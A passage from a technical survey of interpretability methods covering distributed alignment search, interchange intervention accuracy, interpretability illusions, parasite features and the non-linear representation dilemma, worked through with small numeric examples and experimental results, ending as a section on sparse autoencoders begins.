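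In constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern defined in 2019, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons. The sets cannot overlap, though some neurons may belong to none. Code A meets this requirement because one neuron holds a and the other holds b. Code B, the rotated version, does not, because each neuron depends on both variables.

Distributed abstraction adds an invertible function φ, the alignment map, which re-expresses the activation in new coordinates. Each variable then needs its own set of coordinates instead of its own set of neurons. For code B, φ can be the map that turns (h₁, h₂) back into (a, b). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced such interventions in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to allow for distributed representations. They called the earlier methods "localist" and saw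 no reason to assume in advance that different variables use different neurons.

The choice of φ is an assumption about how networks encode information. Researchers usually allow only rotations, which fits the linear representation hypothesis, though some allow any invertible linear map. If they allow every invertible function, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

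### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also developed a way to find the rotation by training, which they named distributed alignment search:

1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates, k, that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and record both activations.
3. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R.
4. Replace k of the base's new coordinates with the source's.
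5. Multiply the result by the inverse of R, put it back in the network, and let the later layers run.
6. Make the same exchange in the algorithm, which runs on the base input but takes the variable's value from the source. Its answer is the target.
7. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the target, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

If the variable occupies a single direction v of length 1, steps 3 to 5 reduce to one formula:

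h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The activation takes the source's value along v and keeps the base's values in every direction perpendicular to v. Researchers have to find k, the size of the subspace, by trial and error, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns k.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. Researchers can test only a sample of these interventions on a large network.

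### The exchange on code B

Suppose a layer uses code B, so that h₁ = (a+b)/√2 and h₂ = (a−b)/√2, and the network outputs +1 if h₁ is greater than 1, and −1 otherwise. The output is correct for all four inputs because h₁ is √2 when a and b are both +1 and at most 0 otherwise.

Let the base be (+1, +1), with activation (√2, 0), and the source be (−1, +1), with activation (0, −√2). Taking a from the source and keeping b from the base should give the state for a = −1 and b = +1.

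Replacing only the first neuron gives (0, 0), a state that no input produces. The rotated coordinates (h₁+h₂)/√2 and (h₁−h₂)/√2 equal a and b. In these coordinates, the base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate gives (−1, 1), and converting back gives (0, −√2), the correct state.

The network outputs −1 after either exchange, so this pair of inputs does not reveal the faulty alignment. The fault appears with base (−1, +1) and source (+1, −1). The algorithm takes a = +1 from the source, keeps b = +1 from the base and outputs +1. But h₁ is 0 for both inputs, so the network still outputs −1 after the first neuron is replaced. Replacing the rotated coordinate instead gives (√2, 0), and the network correctly outputs +1.

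Over all sixteen pairs, the rotated exchange scores 100 percent and the single-neuron exchange scores 75 percent. A network that always answered −1 would also score 75 percent, so interchange intervention accuracy, like probe accuracy, is hard to interpret without a baseline.

The method can also succeed on some variables that no linear probe can read. In code A, let the next layer compute the product as ReLU(a+b) + ReLU(−a−b) − 1. This depends only on a+b, so an exchange along that direction always makes the output equal to the source's product. Both ends of the direction stand for +1 and the middle stands for −1. The alignment map must be linear, but the variable can be encoded nonlinearly within the subspace it finds. An alignment can also succeed trivially if the subspace is the whole layer, because the exchange then always produces the source's output. A good score therefore shows little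 unless the subspace is small or the algorithm's prediction also depends on the base.

### Perfect scores in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that received four objects, w, x, y and z. The correct output was "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) both matched or neither did. The obvious algorithm works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. The network solved the task perfectly. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy in its first layer; chance is about 0.5.

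| Variables in the proposed algorithm | Learned rotation | Best groups of neurons found by search | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Equality of the first pair only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A researcher who tested only groups of neurons would have rejected the obvious algorithm, even though the layer implemented it exactly in rotated coordinates. The first object's identity scored low even with a learned rotation, so learning a rotation did not make every proposal succeed. However, the scores come from the same pairs used to train the rotation, so they do not show how well it generalizes.

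The second experiment shows that a perfect score does not establish what a variable represents. A version of the language model BERT had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In layer 9 the score was again 1.00. But when the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace for word implication, they could replace the identity of a single word with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the subspace actually held the identities of the two words rather than whether one implied the other. In the equality network, the same check did not find the first object inside the equality variable (0.50 to 0.51), which suggests that the network had computed equality itself.

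Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran the method on untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. They treated the experiment as a check that the method cannot build entirely new behaviour from random structure. In small networks, training the rotation did not raise the score. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the score rose because the search had more random structure to exploit. A good score from a wide layer therefore needs to be compared with the score from an untrained layer of the same width, as a probe's score does.

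### A direction that works for the wrong reason

An exchange along a direction changes the output as intended if the activations differ along that direction and a change along it can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of a single direction.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning it has the same value for every input. The network therefore transmits x to the output only through neuron 3.

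With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, an exchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out neuron 3, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the exchange had replaced x. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in the disconnected neuron, and the exchange adds half of that difference to the dormant neuron. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The intervention has created a pathway that the network does not normally use.

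They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" with the correct name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

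Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space are disconnected from all later computation. The researchers therefore split each direction into a connected and a disconnected part and tested the parts separately. The residual stream has no fully disconnected directions, so there they counted as connected only the part that three of the later heads could read.

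The table shows the percentage by which each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in log-odds, and how often the model then chose the other name. A reduction of 100 percent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| What the exchange replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
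| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the residual-stream direction's effect. Replacing the whole MLP activation did not help. The MLP could contain two subspaces that both encode the name's position and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect similar directions to exist in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

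Makelov and colleagues also link the illusion to a puzzle about editing facts. Hase and colleagues had found that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact the model recalls, even if the layer does not seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers such an edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect once the direction's disconnected part is removed. A successful edit therefore does not show where the fact is stored.

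### The dispute over disconnected directions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction can represent a variable faithfully and still have a disconnected part, because the directions in which inputs vary can differ from the directions that later layers read. By their calculation, even neuron 3 of the copying network fails the test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the connected part with x = 1 and x = 5 gives an output of 1.8, so 20 percent of the effect remains.

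That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead exchange everything along the line that contains it, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. In this network, rescaling restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. The output depends on only one line through the activation space, and the connected part of either direction lies along that line. Rescaling therefore restores the full output for the supposedly illusory direction too, so this network can't be used to judge whether the test works.

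The code B network is a better example of their general point. Its output depends only on h₁, so h₂ is disconnected. The direction for a is (1, 1)/√2, half of which lies in h₂. Removing the disconnected part leaves an exchange of h₁ alone, and the score drops from 100 to 75 percent. Yet the full exchange always gives the state that the network would produce for the new values of a and b, so it does not activate anything dormant, although one could object that the network has already merged a and b into a sum and no longer uses a by itself. Reliance on a disconnected part is therefore a reason to suspect an illusion but does not prove one.

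Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 percent right, which they consider a failure to find any structure. They note that the preference for the correct name can fall by about half without changing any answers, for example when that name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a graded measure is still needed, since several components may each contribute part of the effect, and three such contributions together would change the answer.

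Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That direction might only implement an algorithm that returns the source's answer, which would not explain how the model recalls facts. Wu and colleagues want researchers to train on many examples and test on different ones. This criticism does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

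The best evidence against the MLP direction comes from two results that don't depend on the disputed test. Replacing the whole MLP had no useful effect, and a similar direction appeared with random weights. Makelov and colleagues still recommend distributed alignment search, which also found their convincing direction in the residual stream. They suggest using it at such bottlenecks and adding evidence about how other components write to and read from the direction. Geiger, who co-developed the method and co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of the illusion paper.

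The reply also contains a result about computation spread across attention heads. Wu and colleagues looked for name position in layer 8 of the same model and scored about 48 percent on the combined output of that layer's heads. When they searched each head separately, every score was about zero, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20 percent. The measure counts only changed answers, so a component that supplies a tenth of the signal can score zero.

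### Parasite features

The disconnected part of an illusory direction does not affect later parts of the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that distributed alignment search can also combine two directions that the network may use, but for unrelated purposes.

In one thought experiment, a language model makes English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so it continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Someone then adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet an alignment map can combine this inert neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that replacing the subject's gender changes "is" to "are".

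In a two-neuron example, g is −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, s is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the model chooses the verb from s alone. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (+1, −1). The invertible linear map φ(g, s) = (g, s − g) sends these to (−1, 0) and (1, −2). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and s = 1. The model now chooses a plural verb, although both subjects were singular. The exchange raised g by 2 while holding s − g fixed, so s also rose by 2.

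With any linear map, replacing one coordinate has the form

h_new = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base)) w

where the exchange reads a difference along r and writes it along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. A general invertible linear map only requires r·w = 1, so it can read gender, write number and amplify the change. In the example, a rotation halfway between the two neurons moves "the man" only to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. It would succeed if g were −3 and +3 instead, because the difference in gender would then be large enough without amplification.

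Sutter and colleagues call r's source a discriminative direction, because it separates inputs by some property, and the direction that controls the output a steering direction. The result is a parasite feature if the network does not itself connect the two. They admit that this independence is hard to define for a neural network, but say it is enough to show either that the concepts are unrelated in the training data or that moving along one direction does not affect the output boundary along the other.

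They proved that a suitable linear map exists if the two directions are not parallel and the activations satisfy

G/W > (M + t)/(2d)

Along the discriminative direction, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than d away, and W is the largest difference within a class. Along the steering direction, t is the threshold beyond which the output is settled, M is the largest value any activation reaches, and G is the smallest gap between an activation and the threshold. The map has to amplify differences between classes enough to carry any activation past the threshold, but not so much that differences within a class also carry one past it. The inequality means that some level of amplification meets both conditions.

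A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Since a rotation cannot amplify, d must exceed M + t, and the variation within each class must be small in both directions.

### Gender agreement and carrying the one

The experiments used maps that Sutter and colleagues call "rotation+linear", a class only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear transformation to the first two coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The interchange intervention replaces the first coordinate of the result.

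In the agreement task, the proposed algorithm gave masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one. The researchers trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In Pythia-1b, the new maps steered the verb by gender more strongly and consistently than rotations did. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5b, where the new maps' best score was 2.83, compared with 2.03 for rotations. The score is the log of how much more likely the intended kind of verb became relative to the original. But in GPT-2 Medium, rotations scored 2.53 and did as well as the new maps, which scored 2.46, so using a rotation does not rule out parasites.

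The strict definition of causal abstraction rules out this algorithm without any intervention. If the base and source are the same sentence about a woman, the exchange changes nothing, and the model writes "is" where the algorithm predicts "are". The experiment measured how far the exchanges shifted the verb and did not test whether the model followed the algorithm on ordinary sentences. Sutter and colleagues consider this case harmless anyway, since no researcher would seriously propose such an algorithm.

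Their second case is more worrying because the proposed variable is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99 percent accuracy, and the variable is whether the ones digits add up to more than 9, which is when a person would carry the one. The variable is true for 27 + 64 and false for 18 + 11, so replacing its value in the first sum with the value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. A 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues had proposed this algorithm, but rotations could not find the variable. The rotation+linear maps, trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 others, appeared to find it.

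Sutter and colleagues then made three checks:

- **Sweeping the subspace.** They moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional subspace and recorded how the output changed. The sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed by +10 or −10 along the other. In a genuine case of number agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs, and the two directions could be aligned.
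- **Removing the subspace.** Without it, the model still solved 98.8 percent of the sums, compared with 99.1 percent normally and an average of 99.12 percent when they removed random subspaces of the same size.
- **Training for a meaningless effect.** They trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. Each succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time.

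The last result is the most convincing, because no sensible account of addition has a carry that changes the answer by 7. It also works as a general control, much like the random labels Hewitt and Liang used for probes. If researchers can just as easily train the same kind of map to produce an arbitrary effect, success with the intended effect is weak evidence.

The other two pieces of evidence are less conclusive. As Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small loss of accuracy does not prove that the model never used the subspace. A right angle between the two directions is only a sign that they are unrelated, and here the concepts themselves are closely related, since whether to carry determines the tens digit.

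An exchange may also produce activations the network would never reach by itself, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. Checking for unusual activations would catch the dormant neuron in the copying network, but it could miss a parasite. The steering direction may be active in normal use, so the altered activation can resemble one the model produces for other inputs.

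Rotations may miss variables with more complicated encodings, so Sutter and colleagues recommend using more expressive maps when simple ones fail, together with rigorous checks for parasites. Finding a parasite does not show that the proposed variable is absent. Llama may still compute a carry but encode it nonlinearly, in which case no linear alignment map would isolate it.

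## Nonlinear alignment maps: why an unrestricted test passes everything

A nonlinear alignment map φ could capture any carry that Llama encodes nonlinearly, and the definition of causal abstraction allows such a map because it only requires φ to be invertible. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al.) proves that with no further limit on φ, almost any algorithm that gives the right outputs will pass.

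The theorem concerns input-restricted distributed abstraction, the kind that distributed alignment search tests for. "Input-restricted" means that researchers insert only values that the network itself produces on some input, possibly after earlier exchanges of the same kind. According to the theorem, any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

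1. The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the later layers give that answer without a tie. No input needs to produce that activation.
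4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, in an order that matches the order of the computation, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with randomly drawn weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision, even though a ReLU can give different inputs the same value. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though this seems to be rare in practice. None of the five assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

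### A map that contains the answers

A two-neuron example shows how the proof works. The neurons hold (a, b), as in code A, and the network outputs a by reading the sign of the first neuron. A roundabout algorithm for the same task computes the product p = ab and then multiplies p by b, which gives a because b² = 1. The network does not run this algorithm, and its output does not depend on b.

We can number the four inputs 1 to 4 and let φ map the activation for input n to the pair (n, n). Each coordinate then identifies the input and so determines p, and we use the first to represent p. An exchange with base n and source m gives the pair (m, n). If m and n differ, no input produces this pair, so the designer of φ can assign it any unused activation. The designer chooses one whose first neuron has the same sign as the algorithm's answer, which is p from input m times b from input n. There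 are only twelve such pairs and infinitely many activations to choose from, so φ can still be invertible.

Suppose the base is (+1, −1) and the source is (+1, +1). The algorithm takes p = +1 from the source, multiplies it by the base's b = −1 and outputs −1. The network outputs +1 on both inputs, but after the exchange φ produces an activation such as (−5, 0), and the network outputs −1 as required. The score over all sixteen pairs is 100 percent. No linear map could achieve this score, because for any fixed base the required output is the source's ab or its negative, and a linear threshold can compute neither.

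The general proof does the same thing one layer at a time. It chooses φ so that no two activations that occur share a value on any coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations, while each coordinate can take uncountably many real values. Since no layer loses information about the input, every coordinate then determines the value of every variable. The leftover neuron preserves the information about the base that an exchange would otherwise overwrite.

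Exchanges then create combinations that no input produces, and φ matches each of them with an unused activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. A small enough change to an activation leaves the network's answer the same, so uncountably many activations lead to each answer. There are only countably many combinations, so an unused activation is always available. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the later layers only turn the chosen activation into an output.

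### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and measured interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks a group of neurons for each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The nonlinear map is a reversible neural network, meaning that each layer can be undone exactly. Adding layers or neurons makes it more expressive.

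They first returned to the hierarchical equality task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99 percent accurate. With linear maps, the scores for the algorithms that compute equalities dropped substantially in the third layer, which a researcher would normally take to mean that the equalities are harder to find there. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the scores were close to perfect in every layer. Even on untrained networks, the most complex map scored over 80 percent in the first layer, where chance is about 50 percent.

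The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object still scored about 50 percent with every kind of map. The reversible network was probably too small for the map that the theorem requires. It fit 1,000 training examples with over 99 percent accuracy but never exceeded 55 percent on 1.28 million. The layers still held the information, since 1.28 million random inputs all produced different activations. But the trained network gave similar activations to inputs with the same two equalities. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations of two such inputs was about a forty-fifth of the smallest distance for inputs whose equalities differed.

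The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The models again had to supply the right name to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers intervened on the middle layer and let the variable occupy half of that layer's coordinates.

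Sutter and colleagues tested four models, and only the two with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the reversible networks aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. They aligned it less accurately with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. The researchers suggest that the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

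The theorem does not cover models that cannot do the task, because they violate the fifth assumption. Exchanging an input with itself already rules out a correct algorithm for a network that gets the task wrong, just as it ruled out the gender algorithm for verbs. This problem shows up in the network's ordinary accuracy but not in tests on pairs of different inputs, so researchers should always report accuracy next to the interchange score.

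### Simpler maps succeed as training proceeds

The Pythia model with 410 million parameters begins to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. More encouragingly, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. An eight-layer reversible network scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, and a four-layer one did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. The small equality network showed a similar trend.

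So the score of the most powerful map is not evidence of what the model has learned, though the complexity of the simplest map that succeeds does seem to be. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but cannot justify that formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

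### The dilemma

A researcher who allows only linear maps can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, but allowing every map makes a successful test uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

The best evidence of what is lost by allowing nonlinear maps comes from networks trained to use a known algorithm. The input is three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R be true if the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The correct answer is "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm first computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", while the other first computes "Q" and "P or R". Researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second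 algorithm's variables there.

With linear maps, the right algorithm got a perfect score in that layer of each network, while the wrong one scored about 75 percent in the "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" network and about 65 percent in the other. With nonlinear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same in both networks. The task was easy for linear maps because training had put each variable in its own group of neurons, but the result still shows that nonlinear maps can fail to separate a right explanation from a wrong one where simpler maps succeed.

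It is less clear how much a linear restriction misses in practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although some smaller networks do. But this is weak evidence that nonlinear encodings are rare, because most of the searches they cite looked only for linear ones.

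### Several algorithms for one network

A correct alignment may not be unique. As Sutter and colleagues note, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that many algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. Having several alignments is sometimes harmless. In the equality task, an algorithm that tracks both equalities and one that tracks only the first can both be correct, because the simpler one leaves out a detail.

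The two algorithms for the three-pair task are rival explanations because they propose different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues also tested both on a network that they had trained only to give correct answers, and found that the better-scoring algorithm depended on the type of map. "Q and (P or R)" scored higher with linear maps. With one-layer reversible networks, "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" scored almost perfectly, even at a hidden size of four, while "Q and (P or R)" never reached a perfect score in the second layer.

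### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is a kind of lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting. Such a table does not cover new inputs, so one remedy is to require that the map work on them.

One experiment supports this idea. In the main test on Pythia, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training data. When the researchers tested only on names absent from the training data, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model, which can do the task, from the untrained one, which cannot.

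But testing on new inputs is not always enough. The objects in the equality task are lists of random numbers, so practically every object in the test set is new, and maps still scored over 80 percent on untrained networks. The maps that did not distinguish the two three-pair algorithms were also tested on new inputs. A map can succeed for the wrong reason either by memorizing answers or by computing the algorithm itself, and new inputs reveal only memorization. A reversible network that has learned to compare two objects can also compare objects outside its training data.

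Some maps may learn the task themselves. When the researchers trained a map on the untrained 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the map's error stayed level between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. The model's weights were fixed, so only the map could have learned anything.

### Limiting the map's complexity

Another remedy is to limit the map's complexity or penalize it in bits, as Voita and Titov did for probes. This easily rules out a lookup table, which has to specify an activation for each of the N(N − 1) mixed pairs of N inputs, or 12 pairs for four inputs and 999,000 for a thousand.

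A map that computes the algorithm is harder to exclude, because its description need not grow with the number of inputs and can be very short if the algorithm is simple. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute the product ab, so a limit loose enough to admit even simple nonlinear codes may also admit maps that perform the computation attributed to the network. Complexity limits should work best when the proposed algorithm is much more complicated than the map.

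Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe the variables are linear, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Reporting scores for maps of several sizes is more informative than reporting one, as the Pythia results show, but it does not establish how simple a map must be for its success to count. Allowing only linear maps does not guarantee safety either, since parasite features can pass the test even when the map is a rotation.

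### Comparing with an untrained network

An untrained copy of the network provides a baseline for alignment maps, as it does for probes. This control would have ruled out the perfect scores of the eight-layer maps on Pythia but kept the linear results and the result with new names. Sutter and colleagues report that Arora and colleagues have adapted a related control, Hewitt and Liang's check on memorization, to causal abstraction.

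Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can be too strict a test. The small Pythia models were easier to align before training than after it, so a trained network could implement an algorithm and still score no higher than an untrained one. The comparison also shows only that training made a difference, not which algorithm the network learned. In the three-pair task, both algorithms aligned almost perfectly with both trained networks. To choose between rival algorithms, researchers have to test them with the same kind of map, preferably after checking the method on networks whose algorithm they know.

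### What the explanation is for

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and connect it to an older problem in philosophy. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, claims that a system carries out a computation become trivial. Chalmers (1996) replied that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but the theorem brings the problem back, because with an unrestricted map, one can define the parts to suit the computation.

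One solution is to separate implementation from explanation. On this view, a network implements every algorithm that some invertible map reveals, because an experimenter can use the map to control the network in that algorithm's terms. But few of these claims explain much, because people usually want an explanation that also predicts how the network will behave on untried inputs, after further training, or on loosely defined variants of the task.

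Two circuits for the equality task illustrate the difference. Let e₁ be +1 if the first pair of objects matches and −1 if it does not, and define e₂ the same way for the second pair. The obvious circuit computes e₁ and e₂ and then multiplies them. Another computes e₁, separately computes the answer e₁e₂ from all four objects, and outputs that answer. The map φ(x, y) = (x, xy) converts the second circuit's state into (e₁, e₂), because e₁ · e₁e₂ = e₂.

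Yet overwriting e₁ in the alternative circuit does not change the output, since nothing later depends on it. To imitate an intervention on e₁, a researcher also has to replace the rule that computes the final answer. The two circuits also suggest different predictions. A child who solves the task the obvious way, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should be able to compare pairs of arrows without relearning the whole task. There is much less reason to expect this of a child who uses the alternative circuit.

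Geiger and colleagues also argue that a system represents something only if it can misrepresent it. Suppose a network labels one particular unequal pair as equal. Some algorithm will match the network perfectly, including on this pair, and by that algorithm's standards the label is correct. Researchers can call the label an error only if they prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well, and a criterion based solely on perfect fit gives them no grounds for that preference.

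This account gives researchers a reason to prefer some maps but no rule for recognizing them. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of systems and tasks. Researchers can at least test their choice of map by the predictions it leads to. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task.

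They understate the problem when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem promises. Those networks failed to learn a map for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but they did learn maps for the other equality algorithms and for the name task.

### Better scores and known blocks

Part of the problem is interchange intervention accuracy itself, which checks only the final output and so can miss errors in intermediate variables. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. It also reported six controlled experiments, each with a planted fault in the explanation or the system, and interchange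 intervention accuracy detected two of the six faults.

Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. For an intervention ν on the algorithm and a matching intervention μ on the system, it computes

error = D(algorithm's variables after ν, τ(system's state after μ))

where τ translates the system's state into the algorithm's variables and D measures the difference. The measure averages this error over many random interventions. Some of them also add noise to parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant, which should make no difference if the explanation is right. Without this step, the measure missed two of the six faults. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare errors take longer to find. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

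The researchers built the translation τ for each system by hand, so the benchmark does not test whether the measure can reject a contrived map. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the measure alone cannot rule out maps made complex enough to pass.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves which changes of coordinates are harmless once researchers have a correct alignment. In such an alignment, each concept is represented by a block, or group of coordinates. A change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on these blocks if and only if it applies an invertible map, however nonlinear, within each block and then reorders the coordinates.

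Changes that mix blocks, however, can make the value an intervention inserts depend on the current state. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and y₂ = x₂. Apart from notation, this replaces one variable with a product, as in the alternative equality circuit. Setting x₁ to 0 inserts a constant in the old coordinates but copies y₂ into y₁ in the new ones. Some abstractions still hold after mixing because the added terms cancel, but every change outside the permitted class breaks at least one abstraction.

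This restriction differs from a linear one. When the blocks are known, a map can be nonlinear as long as it doesn't mix variables. It can stretch the values within one block unevenly, for example. Rotating code A into code B is ruled out, even though it is linear, because it mixes two one-neuron blocks. But the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues assumes the blocks are known, so researchers who look for them with an alignment map still have to decide which maps to allow.

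## Sparse dictionaries: counting a representation as understood when a few directions rebuild it

A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone, whereas probes and alignment maps start from a variable that a researcher has already thought of. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, so that every activation is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The method has since spread widely, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies on language processing alone.

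### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, which has one number for each direction in the dictionary. There are usually many more directions than neurons. In the standard version,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to a constant, b:

x̂ = Wz + b

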